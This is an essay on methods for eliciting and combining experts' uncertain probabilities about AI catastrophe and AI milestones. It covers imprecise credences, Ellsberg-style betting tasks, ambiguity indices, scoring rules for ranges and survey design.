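The main evidence that such digits are worth keeping comes from *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues. They took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and replaced the exact percentages with coarser values that match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The coarser versions were consistently less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that the best forecasters lost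 the most accuracy, and Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events. On a scale of seven equal steps, for example, a forecaster who believes 1% has to pick the lowest step, which runs from 0% to 14%, and a reader who takes its midpoint will assume 7%.

This result is strong evidence that skilled forecasters should not round their probabilities on questions that resolve. It is weaker support for giving a figure as precise as 17.42% for AI catastrophe, because people who forecast elections and wars can learn from their mistakes, while no one has had feedback on forecasts of extinction. The study compared finer numbers with coarser ones, so it did not test whether forecasters should give a range as well as a number, or whether some questions have no best number.

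### Evidence too thin for a number

Some philosophers think that Ben should not have a point probability. James Joyce argues that evidence is rarely rich enough to justify a precise credence (degree of belief). A standard example, much like Ellsberg's unknown urn, is a coin from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias. Someone who knows nothing else about the coin might say 50% for heads, the same as for an ordinary coin.

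Ben would answer with a second-order distribution, perhaps one that treats every bias as equally likely. But this distribution is also very precise. It implies that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17 in 101, slightly higher than the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. Someone who knows nothing about the coin hardly seems justified in being that precise. Joyce thinks such a person should have a set of probabilities.

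DiGiovanni (2025) similarly argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that we should sometimes suspend judgement about whether one outcome is more likely than another. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, so Clifton concludes that they already accept imprecision in principle and only need to decide how much each case calls for. A defender of precise credences can reply that the friend lacks the time and skill to calculate eight digits, but that the evidence might still support an exact value.

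The choice between these views changes what Ben should do, even in the one-year decision that his doubt did not affect before. If his belief is a range from 1% to 30%, with no distribution over that range to average, the company's expected result runs from a profit of $11 million to a loss of $18 million. Under a worst-case rule, he should refuse. Other rules allow either choice.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that this freedom leads to bad decisions. Suppose someone is offered two bets on the same event in succession. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. The first is a good bet for anyone whose probability is below 60%, and the second for anyone whose probability is above 40%, so a person with a single probability always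 accepts at least one. A person with a range of 10% to 80% finds neither clearly good and may refuse both, giving up the guaranteed $5.

Defenders of ranges can reply that a person who knows both bets are coming should plan for the pair. That answers the example, but it means that a range can guide a series of decisions only if the forecaster also has a rule for combining them. This is a drawback for advice on AI policy, where governments will face many related decisions over several years.

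Ranges are arbitrary too. If Ben can't justify 10% over 11%, he can't justify a range of 1% to 30% over one of 2% to 28% either. The philosopher Aidan Lyon avoids this problem by treating credences as vague. Just as no exact height separates tall people from everyone else, no exact percentage marks where Ben's credence ends. On this view, a point probability and a range describe two aspects of the same vague credence, so an expert can consistently give both.

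*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises an objection to basing policy on such estimates, and none of these formats removes it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, but they hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company that loses the right to release an open model is owed an explanation, and a probability does not provide one, even with a range attached. Carlsmith's six steps come closer, because the company can say which step it rejects and why.

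## Betting tasks in the style of Ellsberg

Stated ranges and second-order distributions depend on experts' ability to put their own doubt into numbers. Betting tasks let researchers infer that doubt from choices, as Ellsberg did with urns. Respondents don't have to decide what "the real probability" of an event means, and researchers can reward them for answering honestly. But people's choices depend both on how unsure they are of the odds and on how much they mind being unsure, and most research on these tasks is about separating the two.

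### Finding a matching probability

Suppose a researcher offers Ben $20 if an AI system passes a certain test by the end of next year. The researcher also lists lotteries with the same $20 prize, each with a known chance of winning. For each lottery, Ben chooses between it and the bet.

| Chance of winning the lottery | Ben's choice |
|---|---|
| 10% | The bet on the AI system |
| 15% | The bet on the AI system |
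| 20% | Either |
| 25% | The lottery |
| 30% | The lottery |

Ben switches at 20%, so his matching probability is 20%. The researcher then picks one row at random and gives Ben the option he chose there. Ben's answers don't affect which row comes up, so he does best by choosing the option he prefers in each row. His need for $20 and his taste for gambling don't affect his matching probability, because both options pay $20 or nothing. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, proved that this holds under a wide family of theories of choice.

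Dimmock and colleagues replaced the list with a short series of questions. Respondents chose between a box with 50 purple and 50 yellow balls and a box with an unknown mix, and won if they drew purple. In the next question, the known box had only 25 purple balls if they had chosen it, and more than 50 if they had chosen the unknown box. The questions stopped when the respondent had no preference, or after six rounds. Finding three matching probabilities took five minutes on average.

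### Belief and attitude in one number

If Ben has a single probability in mind and doesn't mind unknown odds, his matching probability is his belief. To check, the researcher can offer the opposite bet, which pays $20 if the AI system fails the test. If Ben's matching probability for failure is 50%, his two answers add up to 70% instead of 100%, so no single probability fits both.

One common model assumes that Ben has a range of probabilities and values a bet by a weighted average of its worst and best cases:

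matching probability = *α* × (lowest chance of winning) + (1 − *α*) × (highest chance of winning)

The weight *α* represents his ambiguity attitude. At *α* = 1 he considers only the worst case, which is the maximin rule from the dementia example. If his range for success is 10% to 60% and *α* is 0.8, the bet on success is worth 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. His range for failure is then 40% to 90%, so the bet on failure is worth 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%.

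A range of 20% to 50% with *α* = 1 also produces Ben's two answers, and so does a range of 0% to 70% with *α* at about 0.71. The midpoint is 35% in all three cases, so the two matching probabilities give the middle of Ben's range but not its width. He may be very unsure of the odds and mind that only moderately, or be fairly sure and mind the remaining uncertainty a lot. *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2024) gives an example with a bag of colored chips, where the same two answers fit both a range 40 points wide and one 10 points wide.

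### Three periods and their pairs

Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way to measure ambiguity attitudes without knowing what people believe. It needs three events that exclude each other and cover every possibility. For an AI milestone such as high-level machine intelligence, these could be arrival before 2030, arrival from 2030 to 2039, and arrival after 2039 or never. The researcher finds the expert's matching probability for each event and for each pair of events.

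| The bet pays if the milestone arrives | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 15% |
| From 2030 to 2039 | 25% |
| In 2040 or later, or never | 35% |
| Before 2040 | 40% |
| At any time except 2030 to 2039, or never | 50% |
| In 2030 or later, or never | 60% |

The average for single periods, *s*, is 0.25, and the average for pairs, *c*, is 0.50. Someone who has a point probability for each period and doesn't mind unknown odds must have an average of 1/3 for single periods, because the three probabilities add up to 100%. Each period belongs to two pairs, so the average for pairs must be 2/3. This is true whether the person expects the milestone in 2028 or in 2090, so beliefs can't explain any departure from 1/3 and 2/3. Baillon and colleagues use the departures to define two indices:

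aversion = 1 − *c* − *s*

insensitivity = 3 × (1/3 − (*c* − *s*))

Aversion is positive when matching probabilities are too low overall. Insensitivity is positive when they rise too little as an event becomes more likely. A pair of periods is, on average, one third more likely than a single period, so *c* − *s* should be 1/3. For this expert it is only 0.25, so a quarter of the rise is missing and insensitivity is 0.25. Aversion is also 0.25. The two can occur separately:

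| Respondent | *s* | *c* | Aversion | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats unknown odds like known ones | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes unknown odds equally at every level of likelihood | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Moves every answer a quarter of the way to 50% | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The expert above | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If matching probabilities rise in a straight line with beliefs, the researcher can also calculate the beliefs. This expert's answers are three quarters of their beliefs, which are therefore 20%, 33% and 47%. A survey that treated the 15% for "before 2030" as a belief would understate the expert's actual belief by five points. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to other sets of events for which beliefs cancel out.

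### Dutch households and climate negotiators

Dimmock and colleagues ran their questions on a representative panel of the Dutch population. They told half of the panel that one of their choices would be played for a real €15 prize, and their main results come from 666 people in that half. Besides the two-color boxes, they used boxes with ten colors. If the colors are equally common, a bet on one color has a 10% chance of winning, and a bet on the other nine has a 90% chance.

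| Chance with equally common colors | Chose known box first | Chose unknown box first | No preference | Average matching probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 49% | 17% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 68% | 22% | 10% | 40% | 39% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% | 12% | 69% | 89% |

Most people avoided unknown odds when the chance of winning was 50% or 90%, but nearly half sought them out when it was 10%. Average aversion was 0.12. Average insensitivity was 0.41, which means that a ten-point rise in the chance of winning raised the average matching probability by only about six points. The median matching probabilities for the 10% and 90% bets were almost undistorted, so a minority with extreme answers accounts for much of the average insensitivity.

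The result for the 10% bet matters for AI risk because an expert's matching probability for an unlikely event may be well above their belief. A straight line through the Dutch averages would give an event with a 1% chance a matching probability of about 15%, but the line is unreliable that far down. Baillon and colleagues warn that the indices work well only if none of the events is very unlikely, so they are unsuitable for most questions about extinction.

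The individual measurements are noisy. Dimmock and colleagues checked each person's two-color answer by offering a known box 20% better than the one they had judged equal to the unknown box, and then one 20% worse. About 20% of people still preferred the unknown box when the known one was better, and 34% preferred the known box when it was worse. A programming error put some check questions too close to the original answers, which made the inconsistency look worse. The indices still had some connection with behavior, since people with high insensitivity were less likely to own stocks.

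Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, studied people closer to those who will use AI surveys. They interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris, 43 of them negotiators. Given a choice between a 50–50 urn and one with an unknown mix, 57.5% preferred the known urn, 27.5% had no preference and 15% preferred the unknown one. The study didn't measure how strong these preferences were, because it asked only which urn each person preferred.

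Another choice resembled the advice governments receive on AI. Two experts, described in the instructions as experienced and with excellent track records, had assessed an urn. One believed all the balls were red, and the other believed all were black. Someone who trusts both equally should treat the urn as 50–50, but 41 of the 80 participants preferred the urn with known odds. Of those 41, 34 had also avoided the urn with the unknown mix.

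Difficulty with probabilities does not fully explain these choices. Berger and Bosetti also offered an urn that a coin toss would fill with either all red or all black balls. Of the 41 people who correctly treated it as equivalent to the 50–50 urn, 22 still avoided the unknown mix. A policymaker may therefore react differently to a known 50% risk than to a 50% average of two experts who disagree. If a survey publishes only the average, its readers cannot tell these cases apart.

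### Ambiguity or a poor grasp of probabilities

Researchers disagree about what insensitivity measures. Some call it the perceived level of ambiguity. If a person's range has the same width for every event, and they value bets by the formula with *α*, insensitivity equals that width. The expert with the three periods would have ranges of 15% to 40%, 25% to 50% and 35% to 60%, all 25 points wide. The index would then measure how unsure experts are of their own probabilities, which is what an AI survey needs.

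Others see insensitivity as a failure to tell different likelihoods apart, which may have little to do with how much a person knows. Baillon and colleagues tested this with time pressure. According to an earlier draft of their paper (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2016), 104 students in Rotterdam bet on how the Amsterdam stock index would change over the session, which lasted about 25 minutes. Insensitivity was 0.15 for students with no time limit and 0.34 for those with 25 seconds per question. Aversion was close to zero in both groups.

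The hurried students had the same information about the stock market as the others, but less time to use it. They may really have been less sure of the odds, since working out a probability takes thought. Either way, an AI expert who rushes through a survey would look more unsure than one who doesn't. Dimmock and colleagues also recorded insensitivity as high as 2.21. That is too high to be the width of a range of probabilities, and more likely reflects confusion.

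The index can also miss ambiguity completely. Suppose an expert can't decide between two models of AI progress. The fast one gives the three periods probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the slow one gives 10%, 30% and 60%, so the expert's range for arrival before 2030 is 10% to 60%. If they value every bet by the lower of its two probabilities, their matching probabilities are 10%, 30% and 10% for the single periods and 40%, 70% and 40% for the pairs. The averages are 0.167 and 0.50, so *c* − *s* is exactly 1/3 and insensitivity is zero.

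The same happens with any two models, however far apart they are, because the effects on single periods and pairs cancel. This expert's doubt shows up only in the aversion index, which is 0.33. An expert who was just as unsure between the models but gave the best and worst cases equal weight would score zero on both indices. High insensitivity is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity, and low insensitivity is no evidence that ambiguity is absent.

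Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the assumption of equal widths. They could not reject it for winter temperatures in Paris, but they did reject it for exam marks, where ranges were narrowest for the lowest mark. Widths probably vary for AI dates too, because an expert may be quite sure that a milestone won't arrive next year and have little idea about the 2040s.

### Recovering the range itself

To measure the range without this assumption, Abdellaoui and colleagues replaced the lotteries with urns whose odds are only partly known. Such an urn might hold 100 balls, of which at least 10 are red, at least 40 are blue, and the other 50 could be either color, so the chance of drawing red is between 10% and 60%. The researcher looks for an urn that makes Ben indifferent between betting that the AI system passes its test and betting on red, and also between betting that it fails and betting on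 blue.

With a range of 10% to 60% and *α* = 0.8, Ben meets both conditions with this urn. An urn with exactly 20 red balls meets the condition for red, but its 80 blue balls make the bet on blue far better than the bet on failure, which he values at 50%. An urn with between 20 and 50 red balls is too attractive on both colors. Only the urn with the same range as Ben's belief leaves him indifferent for both colors. His dislike of unknown odds doesn't affect this result, because it lowers the value of the urn and the AI bet equally. But someone with the same range and *α* = 0.5 cares only about midpoints and would accept any urn centered on 35%.

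The computer finds the urn through pairs of questions, up to 12 pairs for each event. It then shows the resulting range on a slider with two cursors, and the respondent can correct the range before confirming it. As with an ordinary list, the computer determines the payment by randomly picking one of the choices implied by the confirmed answers and playing it for €20.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried this with 233 students in three experiments. In the first, a bag held 100 green and yellow chips, and participants knew only the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. Their ranges narrowed as the number of draws grew. When half of the earlier draws had been green, 49 of 51 people gave a wider range after 4 draws than after 100, and when a quarter had been green, 45 of 50 did. This is good evidence that the method measures missing information, which the insensitivity index may not.

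The other two experiments used real events. In one, business students judged past applicants' marks in a mathematics exam and in a text-summary exam, where marking is less predictable. Of the 52 students, 35 gave wider ranges for the text summary, a statistically significant difference. In the other, students in Paris judged winter temperatures in Paris and in Sydney. Of the 80 students, 45 gave wider ranges for Sydney, which could easily be chance, so an unfamiliar topic did not clearly widen people's ranges. Nearly everyone gave ranges rather than single numbers, including 79 of the 80 who judged temperatures.

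The first experiment also compared these ranges with ranges that people stated directly. The two kinds had similar widths on average after 4 or 20 draws, but the stated ranges were clearly wider after 100 draws. Asking people directly may therefore exaggerate ambiguity where they know a lot. The correlation between a person's average widths under the two methods was only 0.23. Each person judged different bags under each method, which would lower the correlation somewhat, but it is still weak support for using stated widths to decide which of two experts is less sure.

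The method assumes that people dislike unknown odds equally in an urn and in the subject at hand, but AI experts may prefer betting on their own field, where they feel competent. Suppose Ben's *α* is 0.8 for urns but 0.6 for AI. He then values a bet on success in the test as much as a 30% chance of winning, and a bet on failure as much as a 60% chance. The only urn that matches both has a range of about 27% to 43%, so the researcher would conclude that his range is 17 points wide when it is 50.

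### Why no ordinary score works for ranges

Scoring a stated range would be much quicker than asking dozens of questions about urns. The interval score works for ranges of quantities such as dates, but not for a range of probabilities for a single event. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no score of the usual kind, a single number that changes smoothly with the answer, can make the honest range of probabilities the uniquely best answer for everyone.

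Their example adapts the Brier score. The forecaster gives a range from *p* to *q* and is scored on whichever end turns out better, so the penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. A range of 0% to 100% would then always have a penalty of zero, so the score needs an extra penalty for width. If that extra penalty is *q* − *p*, the total penalty is 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 for a range of 25% to 75% and 0.25 for an answer of exactly 50%, whether or not the event happens. A forecaster whose honest range is 25% to 75% therefore gets a lower penalty by pretending to be sure of 50%.

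Changing the width penalty doesn't help. Every answer has two possible penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. As a point probability rises from 0% to 100%, the first penalty falls smoothly and the second rises. For any range, some point probability has the same penalty if the event happens. If the range's penalty when the event doesn't happen is at least as large as that point probability's, nobody has a reason to report the range instead. If it is smaller, people who believe the point probability should report the range.

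Seidenfeld and colleagues also found an exception, a rule that scores the two ends of the range separately and uses the upper end's score only to break ties on the lower. This rewards honest ranges from people who judge each answer by its worst expected score. But a payment in money is a single number, and adding the two scores together can again make a dishonest answer score better. For example, a person who knows nothing about the event would get a penalty of 2 for the honest answer, 0% to 100%, and 1.5 for claiming exactly 50%.

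In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem against the philosopher James Joyce, who holds both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that thin evidence calls for a set of probabilities. They argue that the two views can't be combined. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* is a 2025 attempt to design scores for ranges despite such results.

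The theorem doesn't apply to the method with partly known urns, because that method pays respondents with bets instead of a score. But the method relies on people treating each choice separately. Someone who treated the whole task as one gamble would do best by reporting 0%, 100% or the full range from 0% to 100%. In the three experiments, only one person gave such answers for more than half of the events.

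### Prizes, catastrophes and delay

Bets on human extinction can't measure even an expert's point probability. Nobody can spend $20 after humanity dies out, so a bet that pays in that case is worthless and its matching probability is 0%. A bet against extinction pays whenever anyone is left to collect, as does a lottery with a 100% chance of winning, so its matching probability is 100%. An expert who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 90% would both give these answers. Because the answers add up to 100%, both experts would appear completely sure that there is no risk.

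Having a stake in the outcome causes a milder version of the same error. Suppose a researcher at an AI company gives a milestone a 10% chance and owns shares that would make them rich if it arrived. An extra $20 might be worth half as much to them in that case as it would be otherwise. Their matching probability is 0.1 × 0.5 divided by (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9), or about 5%. For the opposite bet it is about 95%. These also add up to 100%, so the aversion index would not reveal that the implied belief is about half the real one. Seidenfeld and colleagues list this problem, which economists call state-dependent utility, among their open questions.

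Delay is easier to handle for an event that people would survive. If the bet and the lottery both pay on the same day, waiting reduces their appeal equally and the matching probability stays the same. With the three periods, every bet could pay in January 2040, when everyone will know which period was right. But at a discount rate of 5% a year, a $20 prize paid then is worth about $11 today, which gives a well-paid expert little reason to think hard.

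Payment may matter less for experts than for the public. In the Dutch panel, average ambiguity aversion was 0.07 in the half that played for imaginary prizes and 0.12 in the half that played for real money, and the unpaid measurements rarely predicted economic decisions. The bias from not paying came almost entirely from people with little education. Berger and Bosetti paid only one in every 50 of their policymakers, who could win €50, so the expected payment was about 50 cents per person. An unpaid task might work with AI researchers, though it would lose its main advantage over simply asking them.

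A researcher could also bet on extinction by paying the expert now and asking for more back if humanity survives. Someone who discounts at 5% a year and sees no risk of extinction should agree to repay up to about $307 in 2050 for every $100 received at the start of 2027. An expert with the same discount rate who gives extinction a 10% chance by then should agree to repay up to $341. But someone who sees no risk of extinction and discounts at about 5.5% would accept the same repayment. To infer an expert's probability of extinction from the bet, researchers would have to know the expert's discount rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

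These tasks also take a lot of time. If three matching probabilities take five minutes, the six needed for one question about dates take about ten. That is nearly a quarter of the 44 minutes the median LEAP expert spends on a whole monthly survey. The sessions with partly known urns took about an hour for at most ten events. In the first two experiments, 31 of the people who started failed the comprehension check. A survey of thousands of researchers couldn't use these tasks, but a panel could try them on one or two questions.

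### Nearby events and other people's answers

Researchers could instead use bets on events that will settle soon, such as next year's benchmark scores. These bets can't replace a question about catastrophe, since near-term accuracy was almost unrelated to long-term forecasts in the 2022 tournament. People may also be very sure of their probabilities for benchmarks and very unsure of their probabilities for extinction, or the reverse.

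Bets on nearby events could still help by measuring ambiguity attitude. Berger and Bosetti cite earlier experiments in which people who were pessimistic about unknown odds on one subject tended to be pessimistic about them on others. Suppose a panel measures Ben's *α* with paid bets on benchmarks and gets 0.8. It then asks him to imagine bets on a distant accident that he would survive, and his matching probabilities are again 20% and 50%. With *α* at 0.8, these imply a range of 10% to 60%. The range depends heavily on *α*, since a value of 0.9 would give about 16% to 54%. The method also assumes that Ben feels the same about unknown odds on both subjects.

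The other substitute, a method by Qiu and Weitzel that Abdellaoui and colleagues discuss, pays people for predicting each other's matching probabilities. The researcher can check the predictions as soon as everyone has answered, so the event can be decades away. But the method treats a person's uncertainty about other people's answers as uncertainty about their own. If Ana is sure of her 10% but has no idea what her colleagues would say, she will be recorded as very unsure. An expert who wrongly assumes that most colleagues agree, as many in the AI Impacts survey may have done, will look more certain than they are.

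## One AI question asked four ways

The quickest way to learn how firmly experts hold a forecast is to ask how confident they are in it. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers to forecast when an AI system would first have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain, and to rate their confidence in the forecast as a percentage. The median rating was 51%, compared with 52% among 825 American adults who answered the same questions.

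Such a rating is hard to interpret. A researcher who gives a 25% chance by 2034, and is 51% confident in that, might find anything from 10% to 40% just as reasonable, or only 20% to 30%. The label for 50% was "somewhat confident", so people who weren't sure what the scale measured may have chosen the middle. That would explain why researchers and the public gave nearly the same rating, though both groups may be equally unsure about machine consciousness.

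Ranges, second-order distributions and bets have clearer meanings. Researchers could compare them by asking four random groups of experts the same two questions, one about an event and one about a date, and giving each group a different follow-up.

### Fixing the event and the date

All the experts first read two definitions, which adapt ones that LEAP has already used:

> AI catastrophe: Within some period of five years, more than 10% of the people alive at its start die because of what AI systems do or what people do with them. Do not count people who would have died in that period anyway. The period must end by December 31, 2050.

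> The AI milestone is a commercial AI system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job better than a professional who was in the top tenth in 2025. Running it costs at most five times as much as paying a person for the same work.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to differing definitions. But people in the same organizations who look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions, so a shared definition won't remove all of the disagreement.

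Careful definitions can also fail. METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about whether AI progress might speed up threefold, and saw signs that some participants had read its terms differently. Three test cases would catch some of these misreadings:

> Which of these would count as an AI catastrophe? (a) Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills 15% of people in two years. (b) AI systems take over every government, and 2% of people die. (c) A nuclear war that starts with an AI system's false alarm kills 20% of people.

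The correct answers are yes, no and yes. An expert who rejects (a) because they are thinking only of AI systems that act on their own is answering a narrower question. Researchers can find other misreadings before the survey starts by having test respondents say aloud what they think each question means, as Grace does.

Discussion among the experts is another remedy. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates* used it when cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers develop malware. But discussion also changes people's opinions, so a comparison of question formats should collect the first answers before any discussion.

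### Four versions

The point group answers only these questions, which the other three groups also answer before their follow-ups:

> What is the percent chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050? You may use decimals.

> By the end of which year is there a 25% chance that the AI milestone has happened? By the end of which year is there a 50% chance, and by which a 75% chance? Write "never" for any level the chance will not reach.

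Dreksler and colleagues did not offer "never" as an answer to a similar question, and they warn that this may have made the forecasts too early. Widely spaced years aren't evidence of ambiguity, so the follow-up questions on the date cover only the 50% year.

The range group gets a probe modeled on the one in the dementia study. Suppose an expert has answered 5% and 2045:

> You answered 5%. Is that exact, or did you round or approximate?

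> (If rounded or approximate) If you have an exact number in mind, please give it. If you are unsure of the chance, give the lowest and highest figures you would call reasonable on the evidence you have now.

The questions about 2045 are the same, except that they ask for the earliest and latest reasonable 50% year. An expert whose 25%, 50% and 75% years are 2035, 2045 and 2070 might give 2043 to 2047. This expert doesn't know when the milestone will happen but is fairly sure of the odds. Another expert with the same three years who gives 2032 to 2075 is unsure of the odds as well.

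*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead uses the four-step question to estimate AI risks. That question suits quantities that someone will eventually measure. The probability of a single catastrophe isn't such a quantity, so in the probe, experts state only what they find reasonable.

The second-order group spreads points over its possible later answers, as Carlsmith suggested:

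> Suppose you studied this question full-time for six months and then answered again. Spread 100 points over the answers you might give. You may leave rows empty.

The rows for the catastrophe are below 1%, 1–5%, 5–15%, 15–50% and above 50%. Suppose the expert who said 5% gives them 30, 40, 20, 10 and 0 points. Using the middle of each row, the average is:

0.3 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 32.5% = 6.6%

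This should equal the expert's answer today, so the program shows both 5% and 6.6% and lets the expert change either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that experts tend to report the value they find most likely rather than the average. This could explain such a mismatch, because the average is higher when a few possible answers are very large.

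For the date, the rows are periods in which the new 50% year might fall, and the average of the possible new years need not match today's 50% year. For example, an expert may see a 60% chance that study would convince them the milestone will happen in 2030, and a 40% chance that it would convince them the milestone will happen in 2100. Their 50% year today is 2030, but the average of their possible later answers is 2058.

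The betting group chooses between imaginary tickets:

> Imagine two tickets. Each can send $1,000 to a charity of your choice on January 1, 2051. Assume the charity can use the money equally well whatever has happened. Ticket A pays if there has been an AI catastrophe. Ticket B has a known 10% chance of paying. Which do you want?

The program then lowers the known chance if the expert chose B and raises it if the expert chose A. Four choices place the matching probability in one of 16 bands, which should be narrowest near 0%. The expert then repeats the task with a ticket that pays if there has been no catastrophe, and with narrow bands near 100%. The two answers can show that the expert dislikes unknown odds, but not how wide the expert's range is. For the question about the milestone's date, the tickets pay in January 2041, depending on whether the milestone has happened by the end of 2040.

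The instruction about the charity is meant to keep the prize's value the same in either case, but it is the weakest part of this version. Many people will struggle to imagine a charity that finds $1,000 equally useful whether or not a tenth of humanity has just died.

### How far the answer might move

Every group finishes with a question about resilience:

> Suppose you spent the next month studying this question full-time, including the best arguments against your view. Give a figure that your new answer would have a 10% chance of being below, and one that it would have a 10% chance of being above.

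An expert whose estimate is 5% might predict that after a month of study it would probably be between 2% and 12%. Researchers could check this range, unlike a range around the probability of a catastrophe, by paying a few experts to study for a month and then asking them again. They should not offer a prize for accurate predictions, since experts could win it by sticking to their first answer.

Asking about specific evidence can show what would change people's forecasts. In METR's pilot, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. The median was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. When they were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR warns that figures from so few people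 are fragile, especially as some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. A larger survey could ask each expert which finding would change their answer most. Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to choose in advance the developments that would make them reconsider their plans, and the experts' replies would suggest some to choose from.

### What the questions cost in time

The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes per survey, or about eight minutes a question, including writing a reason that averaged 92 words. Murphy and colleagues had told the experts to expect 30 to 40 minutes. The real time was probably longer than 44 minutes, because the clock stopped whenever an expert left the survey page to look something up.

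The times in the table are based on eight minutes for each main question and one minute for the resilience question. The follow-up times are guesses, except the one for bets, which is consistent with the Dutch households needing five minutes for three matching probabilities.

| Group | Follow-up, per question | Total for the event and the date |
|---|---|---|
| Point | None | 18 minutes |
| Range | 1.5 minutes | 21 minutes |
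| Second-order | 3 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Betting | 3.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| One person answering every version | 8 minutes | 34 minutes |

Someone who answered every version would also tend to make the later answers match the earlier ones. After giving a range of 0% to 20%, few people would put points on 50%. Random assignment avoids this and cuts the average time to 22 minutes, half the time a normal LEAP survey takes.

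The AI Impacts survey randomly assigns most of its questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents and takes about 15 minutes. The drawback is that fewer people answer each question. If all 339 LEAP experts took part, each of the four groups would have about 85 people, and the share of experts who give a range would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 2,778 respondents to the AI Impacts survey would form groups of about 694, with a margin of about 4 points, but that survey would have to leave out the written reasons to stay short.

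Asking every expert every question requires unusually committed people. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated ten features of a ransomware attack, such as the number of attackers, at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, a range, their confidence in that range and a reason. After a workshop, they estimated everything again. Murray and colleagues say a process like this takes weeks or months.

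Even these volunteers gave some odd answers. One gave an estimate that was a third of the level without AI, apparently overlooking that baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Tiredness may have caused these answers, though the second expert may have meant theirs.

### Putting five answers together

Suppose five experts in the range group give these chances of an AI catastrophe:

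| Expert | Point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1–5% |
| B | 5% | 0–20% |
| C | 5% | 5–5% |
| D | 10% | 2–30% |
| E | 20% | 10–40% |

An ordinary survey would publish the median point, 5%. The ranges can be combined in several ways:

| Method | Combined range |
|---|---|
| Average the lower ends and the upper ends | 3.6–20% |
| Take the median of each | 2–20% |
| Drop the highest and lowest of each, then average | 2.7–18.3% |
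| Take the lower quartile of the lower ends and the upper quartile of the upper ends | 1–30% |
| Let each expert's weight vary from zero to double, as the climate study did | 0.8–32% |
| Take the envelope, from the lowest end to the highest | 0–40% |
| Keep only the values that all five accept | None |

No value is in all five ranges, because C accepts only 5% and E accepts nothing below 10%.

Research on combining ranges mostly concerns quantities with a known true value. Park and Budescu re-analyzed 90% ranges that 95 students and bank traders had given for 20 quantities. Individual ranges contained the true value 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Averaging the ends helped only a little. The envelope of a large group contained nearly every true value but was too wide to be informative. The quartile method was a good compromise. In another data set,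 with 80% ranges, its ranges contained the true value 81.5% of the time for groups of eight, while averaging never got above 65%.

The best method for combining people's ranges depends on how overprecise the individuals are. In a third data set, people's 90% ranges already contained the true value 82% of the time, and the quartile method made the combined ranges too wide. Averages and medians did better.

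*Collective wisdom* (Lyon, Wintle and Burgman, 2015), a meta-analysis, found that the most accurate method was to remove outliers and average the rest. More complicated methods, which took account of people's confidence levels and the width of their ranges, were no more accurate. Park and Budescu point out that this analysis scored a range by how close its midpoint was to the truth, so it does not show which method gives ranges of the right width.

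Weighting experts can help when combining their probabilities of events. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) weighted experts by measures such as how informative or asymmetric their estimates were. Most of the methods they tested were similarly accurate, and most beat the simple average and the median. But weighting the five experts above by how narrow their ranges are would be a mistake, because C's range has no width and would get all the weight.

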